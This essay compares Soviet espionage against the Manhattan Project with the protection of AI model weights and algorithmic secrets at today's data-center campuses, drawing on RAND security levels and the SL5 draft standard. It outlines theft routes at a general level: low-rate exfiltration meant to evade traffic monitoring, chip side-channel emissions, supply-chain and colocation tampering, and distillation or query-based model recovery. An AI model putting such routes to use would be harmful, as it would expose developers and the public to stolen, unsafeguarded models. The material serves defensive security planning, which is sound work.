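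Prisoners built the plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk, and faults interrupted its work soon after it started. Holloway recalls a year-long shutdown, which seems too long, since the reactor had to supply the plutonium for a test only fourteen months after it started. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the reactor was working satisfactorily by the autumn of 1948. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a Russian book on the subject, Holloway writes that the gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium also had a difficult start, and that haste harmed workers' health and the environment.

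The Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first bomb. The United States took about as long, from Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago in December 1942 to the Trinity test in July 1945, even though it had to invent the design that the Soviet team had throughout. Without that design, a country recovering from invasion might have been much slower.

### How many years?

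Americans made the earliest estimates in the shock that followed Fuchs's arrest. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass had together saved the Soviet Union 18 months "as a minimum". The committee did not suggest that the Soviet Union could never have built a bomb alone.

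The Committee argued that the spies had let Soviet engineers avoid mistakes and expensive false leads. Of the three processes at Oak Ridge, the United States later relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion, the one Fuchs knew. The Committee supported its figure by arguing that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the Americans had known early in the war what the Russians had learned by the end of 1945.

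That comparison measures how useful the information would have been to a country with America's uranium and industry, so it is a poor guide to how useful it was to the Soviet Union. The Committee also had no access to Soviet records. Holloway, who later saw some of them, says that the Soviet Union pursued every path, as the United States had. The Russians would also have learned about some of the false leads from the published Smyth Report, without any spying.

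Larger estimates are harder to defend. William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter who had visited Los Alamos, wrote that Fuchs's former colleagues there thought he had saved the Russians at least a year, but Laurence believed it was at least three years and possibly ten. Ten years would mean that, without Fuchs, Soviet physicists would have needed until 1959 to build an atomic bomb. Yet by 1941 they had worked out roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and in 1953 they tested a hydrogen bomb of their own design.

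Haynes and Klehr write in *Venona* that the theft brought the Soviet bomb "several years sooner" and at a substantially lower cost. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Haynes says the Soviets already had the theory and gained practical knowledge of which methods worked, which let them build the bomb with a fraction of the time, money and manpower the Americans had used. But the Soviet workforce in 1951 was nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak of 125,000 contractor employees. The Soviet figure includes miners and dates from two years after the first Soviet test, but it still makes a manpower saving on that scale unlikely. Haynes's claim that a ruined country would have found the project harder to afford without the spies is more plausible.

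Flerov told an interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). He had reason to play down their role. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes how, by the 1990s, Russian scientists and intelligence veterans were fighting bitterly over who deserved the credit. Still, Flerov's figure matches Dean's, and Dean had no reason to protect the reputation of Soviet physics. Holloway gives no number in his interview, but says that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead more slowly without the intelligence.

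American forecasts made the gain from espionage look bigger. In 1946 one group of physicists predicted a Soviet bomb in about five years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, while Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. Compton's low opinion of Soviet industry accounts for much of the two decades that the spies seem to have saved by his estimate.

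A rough calculation supports the low range. A bomb needs both a design and material, so the later of the two sets the date. The plutonium reactor started in June 1948, which rules out a bomb much before 1949 however good the design. Without spies, Soviet physicists could not have discovered plutonium's spontaneous fission until they had samples, in 1947 at the earliest. Los Alamos ran into the problem in 1944 and needed about a year to produce a working implosion bomb. If the Soviet team had taken one to three years, its design would have been ready between 1948 and 1951. The theft would then have saved between zero and about two years, plus any time gained from the spies' information on reactors.

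Even one year may have mattered. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Haynes reports that Stalin gave the new bomb as one of three reasons for finally approving the attack, alongside the Communist victory in China and an American speech that left South Korea outside the area the United States promised to defend. If the test had come a year later, Stalin might have waited to approve the invasion, though he had been willing to blockade Berlin when only the Americans had the bomb. Haynes and Klehr also suggest that, with less successful espionage, the bomb might have come after Stalin's death in March 1953, but the evidence doesn't support a delay of three and a half years.

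### What a stolen design is worth

Knowing how gaseous diffusion worked did not give the Soviet Union the capacity to use it quickly. The Joint Committee ranked Fuchs's material on the process among his most damaging disclosures, but the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so the process contributed nothing to its first bomb.

Fuchs's reports on the hydrogen bomb were even less useful as a design. They described the scheme that Edward Teller's group was considering in 1946, which was wrong. Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that anyone who followed it would fail as the Americans had. Research by German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist, supports this by showing that Soviet physicists worked on the scheme without success until early 1954. Fuchs had also passed on a sound idea, using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel, but the Soviet scientists did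 not see its importance, and neither did Teller until 1951. The hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 came from Andrei Sakharov, whose group had not received Fuchs's reports.

The plutonium design was worth much more because it was correct, and because the Soviet Union had physicists who could test it and a government prepared to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the rest of the project. Any other government that received Fuchs's papers in 1945 would still have had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium before it had a bomb.

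## How does an AI campus differ from a wartime atomic site?

A thief who copied an advanced AI model would have much less left to do than a spy who stole atomic bomb designs, because the model weights are the finished product and run on computers that the thief may already own. An AI campus also lacks most of the protection that the Manhattan District got from secrecy and wartime law.

### What copied weights are worth

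Running a stolen AI model takes little hardware, whereas the Soviet Union, short of uranium, needed more than four years to turn Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb into a test. A large model's weights can take up several terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 could hold a two-terabyte model and a few dozen could run it. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 818,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. A company needs computing on that scale to train new models and serve millions of customers, but a foreign government could run a stolen model for its own hackers or engineers with a tiny fraction of it.

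Stolen model weights lose their value faster than a stolen bomb design. The 1945 bomb design still worked in 1949, whereas a model that is among the best when someone steals it will probably be well behind a year or two later. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn to train models himself. Algorithmic secrets would help him train them, and they are the closest match to the implosion design. A researcher can carry them in his head, and they stay useful for later models, but only to someone with a very large amount of computing power.

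*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls model weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and because their size makes them harder to smuggle out. Copying two terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, and someone watching the traffic might notice. But an intruder with six months could take the same file at about one megabit per second, roughly what a video call uses. The same report notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or even years. The size of the weights therefore helps protect them only if the company closely monitors its outgoing traffic.

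Once the file is abroad, the government has few ways to limit the damage, whereas Groves could at least try to buy up the world's uranium ore. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

### Two campuses in figures

Abilene, Texas, and New Carlisle are among the largest AI campuses now running. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and the only user is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Crusoe constructed the buildings at Abilene, Oracle owns the hardware, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses it.

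| | Wartime sites | New Carlisle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 90 square miles at Oak Ridge, 560 at Hanford | Just under 2 square miles | About 1.7 square miles |
| Power | One seventh of US electricity at Oak Ridge | 1,037 megawatts | 824 megawatts |
| Construction workers | Nearly 50,000 at Hanford | About 4,000 | About 6,000 |
| Permanent staff | Almost 34,000 at Oak Ridge's Y-12 and K-25 plants | At least 1,000 promised | About 300 expected |

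The power figures are Epoch AI's estimates of what the computers alone can draw, and cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent. New Carlisle's area comes from Weise and Metz in The New York Times in June 2025, and Abilene's comes from Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus*. The New Carlisle construction figure is rough, and rests on The Indiana Citizen's report that more than twice the town's population of under 2,000 passed through each day at the height of the work. The Abilene staffing figures come from Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene*, which likens the 300 permanent jobs to those at a large supermarket.

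Larger campuses are planned. Meta's Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, is expected to have 5,000 megawatts of computing capacity, 7,500 construction workers at the peak and about 1,000 permanent staff, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

An AI campus has so few permanent staff that a company could investigate each of them thoroughly. Abilene, for example, will have fewer permanent staff than the CIC Detachment had members. Construction is harder to control, because thousands of contractors' employees come and go while the equipment is being installed, and a spy among them could tamper with cables or cooling systems before anyone switches them on.

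The bigger difference is where the scientists work. The Army put the people who understood the bomb inside the fence at Los Alamos, but most of an AI company's researchers work in city offices and use the campus's machines over a network. A guard at New Carlisle would therefore rarely see the people who know Anthropic's algorithmic secrets.

### Campuses that nobody can hide

Indiana's governor announced the New Carlisle campus on 25 April 2024 as the largest planned capital investment in the state's history, according to the Indiana Economic Development Corporation's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024). Land clearing was already visible from space, and Epoch dates its start to 9 February. Epoch has since followed the site building by building, using satellite photographs of roofs and generators. An air-quality permit filed in May 2026 showed how much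 power the next fourteen buildings would have, nearly two years before Epoch expects them to open. Epoch tracks 99 AI data centers this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite photographs as an independent check on permits and company announcements.

Outsiders can see the buildings but not what the computers inside are doing, so Epoch often has to assume that a building is working about five months after its roof is finished. Companies can also keep some plans quiet for a while. Meta bought about 1,400 acres next to Hyperion without announcing it, but the purchase was in the news by February 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*).

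Groves kept almost all of Congress from knowing what Oak Ridge was for, whereas voters in small towns now decide whether a company can build a data center. On 3 November 2026, they voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The results included five complete bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water and electricity use, noise, land and the strain on local grids.

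This openness probably adds less to the risk of theft than it seems to. Soviet intelligence got the implosion design from people who already worked at Los Alamos, so it didn't have to find the site first. Secrecy did cut the KGB off from Fuchs for about half a year, and an AI company can't count on a delay like that. Openness matters more for sabotage, because a published map of generators and substations would help anyone planning an attack.

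### Private firms under ordinary law

The Army could seize land and draft suspected spies, and most newspapers kept quiet about atomic energy when the government asked them to. AI companies have to buy their land and get local permits, and reporters can write about them freely. A company can dismiss an employee it suspects and call the FBI, but it can't send him to a base in northern Canada, as the Army did with Hiskey, and the dismissed employee might be working for a competitor within weeks.

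Wartime powers did not always help security. The draft brought the Soviet spies Greenglass, Seborer and Koval into the project, whereas an AI company chooses its own staff.

Groves could settle security matters with an order, whereas the federal government could make security rules for these companies but has mostly failed in its recent attempts. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes three. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who was renting their computers to train AI. In January 2025 another rule limited where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Both are now effectively dead. The department also drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment to American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026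 to avoid antagonising Beijing.

Companies have a strong motive to protect weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. IAPS still expects them to spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country and on other companies. After a serious breach in 2023, OpenAI concluded that the attacker had no link to a foreign government, and it did not notify the authorities.

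### Suppliers, networks and customers

The Manhattan District split its orders among suppliers so that none of them would learn too much. With an AI campus, there is also a worry that a supplier might hide something harmful in the equipment. Data centers depend on some components made in China, and IAPS warns that an attacker could tamper with such parts before they arrive. Products made elsewhere may also be at risk. Inspecting everything would be slow because a campus has hundreds of thousands of chips, as well as power and cooling equipment.

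The campus also has to be connected to the outside world. Hanford sent its plutonium only to Los Alamos. New Carlisle trains models and runs them for customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so data must flow in and out all day. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect model weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that its weights can't be extracted. A company could train models on an isolated network, but it earns money by letting customers use them.

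### Theft without an insider

An intruder can attack an AI campus remotely, starting with a stolen password or a software flaw and then looking for a route to the model weights. In 1945, the Soviet Union needed somebody to carry papers out of an atomic site. Classified networks do not guarantee protection, since foreign governments frequently break into high-security government systems, according to IAPS.

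Some attacks do need a person nearby, but that person doesn't have to work for the AI company. In a colocation data center, several companies rent racks of servers in the same building. Shah and Feldman estimate that more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centers are colocation sites, and that these hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company might train a model inches from servers rented by a Chinese one. Another tenant, or a short-term contractor who replaces broken machines, could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part. IAPS also warns that attackers could measure a chip's electrical or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys.

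Shah and Feldman do not describe any theft of weights by this route. The risk is lower at a campus like New Carlisle, which has one user, than at the smaller and foreign sites where companies rent extra capacity. Local opposition in the United States adds to the risk, though. Shah and Feldman point out that state limits on construction worsen a shortage of space, and that companies are taking whatever space they can get.

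In distillation, someone sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them, all without breaking in. Tschirhart and Stockton call this a partial reconstruction of the weights, which is a little misleading because the new model has different weights and only learns to behave like the old one. They also mention a more literal kind of theft, in which researchers recovered parts of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it queries.

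In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

None of the District's measures would have addressed distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. An enemy could measure the damage at Hiroshima but had no way to query the bomb. An AI company's model has to answer customers' queries, and from the answers alone the company may struggle to tell a busy customer from a rival collecting training data.

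### What carries over

Both kinds of project depend on insiders who need the secrets to do their jobs. Nevo thinks most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights of its strongest model. The group that needs this access may therefore be small, like the few hundred people who knew most about the bomb, but Fuchs was one of those few hundred. Algorithmic secrets are probably harder to confine, because many researchers need some of them every day.

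Talent is scarce, as it was during the Manhattan Project. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, and Tschirhart and Stockton doubt that investigators could complete background checks on many of them. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, among them Fermi, Bethe and Teller. Yet five of its seven known spies were Americans, so a rule based on birthplace would have driven away people the project needed and still missed most of the spies. But Beijing may be able to put pressure on a researcher through relatives in China, which Moscow could not do to Hall.

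AI companies also have less power to make their researchers accept restrictions. The policy researcher Dean Ball told Tschirhart and Stockton that if a government project sent top engineers to rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". Tschirhart and Stockton overstate the contrast with Los Alamos because they believe its staff could not communicate with the outside world at all. Letters went out through the censors, and local workers came in by bus. Still, physicists who wanted to build the bomb had only one American employer, and most of them thought they were racing Hitler.

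AI campuses, like the Manhattan Project's sites, are being built in a hurry. Groves let speed override security because he feared a German bomb, whereas AI companies are racing one another as well as China. At New Carlisle, builders went from clearing the land to seven working buildings in about sixteen months. Security is cheaper, and sometimes only possible, if engineers design it in from the start, and IAPS thinks the data centers now going up are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

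The opponent can wait years for access. Koval returned to the United States around the end of the 1930s, years before the Army sent him to Oak Ridge. Tschirhart and Stockton describe state hacking organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which run operations for years and can recruit employees while they attack the network. A company that blocks one of these routes may only push them towards the other.

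### Does the nuclear comparison fit?

Some writers defend the comparison on the basis of danger and politics rather than technical similarity. Chakravorti (2026) argued in Foreign Policy that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons, not to electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because AI and nuclear weapons both brought risks to whole societies and early years of brinkmanship and weak institutions. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they thought might destroy humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. If he is right, AI companies will find it as hard as Groves did to slow down for security.

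Gibbons makes a strong case against the comparison with nuclear weapons. A president's order to launch them could kill millions of people in half an hour, whereas when the head of an AI company releases a model, the harm comes later, through other people's misuse. She quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing such a widely useful capability to the public. She accepts that the comparison is a useful warning against giving individuals so much responsibility, but thinks its popularity is misdirecting policy when the government needs time to deal with AI's many threats. Her argument shows a limit of campus security, which cannot prevent people from misusing a model that a company has chosen to sell. Theft would still add to the danger, because a thief could take models that the company had decided not to release and run them without its safeguards.

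AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that rules singling out a few dangerous materials and weapons suit AI badly because it is a general-purpose technology. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, sees the main difference as economic. Private wealth and borrowed money drive AI, and he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The risk of a crash gives a modern government a reason to hesitate over any security rule that would slow construction, as the shelved limits on Chinese equipment suggest.

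A 2025 article in The National Interest raises a different objection, that American officials have misread the Manhattan Project. It argues that the bomb came from decades of publicly funded, open science shared with allies, especially Britain, as well as three years of secret work. The article is right about the physics, which was public until 1940. But the alliance also brought the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs into the project, on a British assurance that nobody in the United States checked.

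Most of these objections concern how governments should regulate AI, or whether they should race to build it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical comparisons can still inform policy where the technologies differ. For security, the comparison fits algorithmic secrets best, because a trusted researcher can carry them out in his head, as Fuchs did. It fits model weights less well, because a thief on another continent might steal them over a network, which was impossible with a physical plant like K-25.

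## Do current plans for securing AI campuses fix what failed in the Manhattan Project?

The plans that researchers and companies have drawn up since 2024 would make model weights much harder to steal. They offer less protection for algorithmic secrets, because a trusted researcher can still leave with them in his head, as Fuchs could with the implosion design. They are weakest on background checks, which might have kept out most of the wartime spies. A private company can't see what an intelligence service knows about an applicant.

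### RAND's five security levels

Most of these plans use a scale that the research organisation RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Each level is a standard of defence that should stop a certain class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker making a moderate effort | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
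| SL3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND cautiously defines a system at SL5, the top level of its scale, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

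The wartime theft cost the Soviet Union very little, so money is a poor measure of it. Fuchs volunteered, and his courier, Harry Gold, said he paid for his own travel. RAND partly allows for low-cost thefts by placing insiders at SL3 whatever their budget. But SL3 is meant to stop an employee acting alone or a criminal gang. Soviet intelligence collected Fuchs's papers and trained Koval as an agent, so stopping people like them would take SL4 or SL5.

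### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, began work in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. By March 2026, about 100 people were working on the technical side. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's first draft, covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

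The Task Force may still be too late. It is mainly planning for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, SL5 will probably come after that point. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training programme, describes a plan to build a prototype SL5 data center with leading AI companies.

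Under the draft, a company would train and use its strongest models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, small isolated systems called weight enclaves would hold only the models and the software needed to run them. Staff could not write or try out code there, and every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it was used. Two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Anyone else would need an escort, as uncleared workmen did at Los Alamos.

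The draft's most original part is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave. The draft leaves the figure to each company. As a rough example, a connection limited to 100 kilobits per second could carry enough text for about 500 people reading at a normal speed, but a thief who took over the whole connection would need about five years to send out a two-terabyte model. The limit would hold even if nobody noticed the theft, and even if the thief had a clearance.

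The limit would not suit a company that serves the public. A million people reading at once would need about 2,000 times as much capacity, and a thief using all of it could take the same model in about a day. In the talk *Security*, Task Force co-leader Thiergart (2025) left open whether a company could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. The limit would also not protect ideas, since a 3,000-word description of a new training method would pass through it in under two seconds.

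### Two signatures and a record of every read

Software can enforce rules that the Manhattan District could only write into its regulations. Under the draft, two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and the company can split the cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone. The US National Security Agency introduced a similar rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files in 2013. Tschirhart and Stockton report that the agency now requires two authorised people for decisions involving sensitive data.

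Computers can also log every file that someone opens, whereas nobody at Los Alamos could have recorded who looked at the papers that scientists left out at night. Software can then flag an employee who suddenly opens hundreds of files unrelated to his work. This would help against ordinary insider theft, such as Thiergart's example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

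Two-person approval and access logs would have done little against the wartime spies. Fuchs worked on implosion, so a log would have shown him reading what he was supposed to read, and a colleague would have approved his requests. Greenglass drew sketches of moulds he had made himself. Koval's work in radiation safety took him around the plants, and he could have remembered what he saw without opening a file. These measures protect secrets that people have to copy, and all three men could have given away much of what they knew without copying anything.

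### Protecting ideas

In July 2026 RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which contains a companion scale for algorithmic secrets. The paper explains that these secrets are worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. It counts 44 ways to steal them. The experts consulted worried most about the human ones, such as bribery, planted job applicants and employees who talk too freely at a conference.

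Current plans make compartmentalization the main defence. RAND describes what each level of protection would take, without recommending that any company adopt it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third adds formal compartments with code words and separate secrecy agreements, and the fourth uses encryption to keep the compartments apart, so that no single insider can collect everything. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. Researchers would need government clearances or something equivalent, would face travel restrictions and could not work on the secrets from home. The measures also include living quarters on the site.

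This is the Manhattan District's system and the closed town at Los Alamos, with stronger controls. The ban on working in two top compartments would have kept Fuchs from working on uranium separation in New York and then on implosion at Los Alamos. But the Soviet Union's first bomb used only the implosion design, which he would still have known. Compartments would not have affected Greenglass much, because the District had already told him almost nothing. The travel rules at Los Alamos did not keep Fuchs from driving to Santa Fe.

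The fourth level also includes deliberate misinformation, often called a canary trap. Each reader gets a slightly different false detail, so a leaked copy identifies the leaker. This works if the owner sees the leaked copy, which the Americans could not do until they began reading Soviet cables. Giving Fuchs false figures would also have been dangerous, because his calculations went into the bomb.

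AI makes compartments harder to maintain. Companies give their internal coding assistants access to much of their code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant might show an employee secrets from a compartment he isn't allowed to access. At Hanford, a foreman could get a pencil sketch of only the part he had asked about. An assistant would need to limit what it shows each user in the same way.

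### Who gets a clearance

In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for locking down the AI companies. He wanted data centers with no outside connection, researchers working in the sealed rooms that US agencies use for secret intelligence, and approval from several people before any code runs. He also wanted security clearances and constant monitoring. He estimated that thousands of people at the companies had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

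Concentrating surveillance on a few dozen people addresses a wartime failure, when the District spread its checks across hundreds of thousands. It is also feasible. Following one person day and night takes about five agents working ordinary weeks, so 50 people would need about 250 agents, fewer than the 309 members of the CIC Detachment. Such surveillance would probably have caught Fuchs on one of his trips to Santa Fe. It would have missed Greenglass, a machinist, and Koval, a soldier who worked in radiation safety, unless the District had considered their jobs important enough to include them.

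Aschenbrenner thought only the government could provide security at this level, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison. Manhattan Project employees faced the Espionage Act, but it did not deter spies motivated by their beliefs.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the company Gladstone AI, considers how the government could secure a national AI project. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They based this largely on the judgement of unnamed former officials, so outsiders can't check it. A former OpenAI researcher also told them that the company had known for months about two flaws that together would have let someone reach its most valuable model and copy it unnoticed. Weight enclaves would address this problem.

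Their main proposal on staff is a new clearance process. They say the existing one for top secret work is too slow and ignores useful information, including much that is public. An expert told them that investigators may never learn of a criminal record in one county if the person moves to another. A broader search might have exposed Koval, whose official story left out his years in Moscow, but only if someone had asked where he was living then and who had known him there.

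The SL5 draft contains a private version of this. Companies would assign every job to one of five levels. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and investigators would interview people in the top two levels and their references. The company would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. Interviews might have exposed Greenglass through his Communist brother-in-law, if his job had been in the top two levels. They would have helped less with Fuchs, because the warning about him was in a government file that no employer could have read.

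The first open question Thiergart and colleagues list is whether private vetting is good enough for SL5, or whether companies need the government's help through secret contracts or new laws. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the government should vet everyone who works on the riskiest models and classify both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Even government vetting would not be enough if it relied on an ally's word, as the District did with Fuchs.

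### Remote sites and Energy Department land

Harris and Harris also recommend new buildings in open country, because sensitive microphones can pick up a conversation in a downtown office. This would repeat the isolation of Los Alamos and make eavesdropping harder, but it would not stop an employee with a pass from leaking secrets.

In July 2025 the Energy Department announced that it had chosen four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina and the Oak Ridge Reservation. These sites have plenty of space and existing security forces, which would help against intruders and saboteurs. They would help less against insiders such as George Koval, a Soviet spy who worked inside the fence at Oak Ridge. They would also do little to protect a company's algorithmic secrets, because the people who know them would mostly stay in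 its city offices.

The department's laboratories have also begun to use companies' models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This puts valuable model weights inside one of the best-guarded laboratories in the country, but CSIS warns that such partnerships also create new risks. Data would pass between laboratories, companies and universities, some with weaker defences. A foreign government trying to steal a commercial model might also appear to be spying on nuclear systems, which could provoke a much stronger American response.

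IAPS's proposals deal with buildings and equipment. They include a security standard for AI data centers, funding for research into neglected defences, a system for companies and governments to share reports of break-ins, and a shift away from Chinese parts. The last resembles the District's control of its suppliers. None would have kept out Fuchs, Greenglass or Koval. The reporting system does address another wartime failure, though. The District gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944, but neither organisation investigated him. Somebody would need to have the duty to follow up a modern report.

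### What companies and governments had done by late 2026

In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps the most advanced were starting on parts of SL4. That estimate is now a year and a half old.

Companies have since tightened security, mostly with measures the District would recognise. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises an investigation by the Financial Times that November:

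- OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security since August 2025 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.
- Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says that it vets employees strictly and monitors for insider risk.
- Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building, which other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

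The last of these resembles the inner fence at Los Alamos and has the same limit, because everyone who knows the laboratory's secrets works inside it. The hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic matters more. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more. It also warned that foreign governments could put pressure on staff after they joined. A company that looks for false identities is at least trying to catch spies like Koval. Most of these details come from the companies or people familiar with their plans, so they show what the companies have bought but not how well it works.

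The US government has done less about theft. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers as internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls cover dangerous abilities and models that break into other systems. The article mentions neither spies nor stolen weights. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, which could in time include protection against theft.

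Congress had a more direct proposal in 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Arnold describes as a bill instructing the NSA to write a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems. The playbook would give companies good advice but would not by itself give them access to government files on applicants.

### Foreign-born researchers

Strict clearance rules could exclude much of the AI workforce, including many of the companies' best people, because ordinary US clearances go to citizens. A senior researcher at one leading American company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers there were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens.

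Hardly anyone who wants tighter security proposes excluding foreign researchers. Harris and Harris suggest expanding the Limited Access Authorization programme, which lets the national laboratories employ some foreign specialists on restricted work. Thiergart argues that AI companies could not replace their foreign researchers, and that the United States should welcome anyone who wants to join its side and can pass a new kind of check. The work of the Manhattan Project's foreign-born physicists supports her argument, though Fuchs's spying shows that the check must be thorough.

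A remote site could drive away other staff, including Americans. Harris and Harris think many of the best researchers would move anyway, because they see the work as a calling. Thiergart, who has worked closely with the companies, says none of the leading engineers want to move to the desert. The draft standard she later co-wrote therefore allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, linked to the data centers by encrypted lines.

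### Slower work

The plans disagree most about compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their defence of algorithmic secrets on it. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme form the government uses would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and a ban on working in two compartments would prevent that. Los Alamos avoided this problem by letting its scientists talk to each other, and Fuchs exploited that openness.

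In April 2025, Sella Nevo of RAND told Tschirhart and Stockton that SL5 would not put a whole company into sealed rooms, and that its strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on the strongest models. In a later essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, he proposed a national effort to reach SL5. His claim about SL5's limited reach holds for weights but is less convincing for algorithmic secrets. A 2026 report on those secrets, which Nevo co-wrote, says that the top two levels would probably change how a whole organisation works. The experts consulted for the report mostly agreed on the benefits and costs of such measures, but not on whether the measures were worthwhile.

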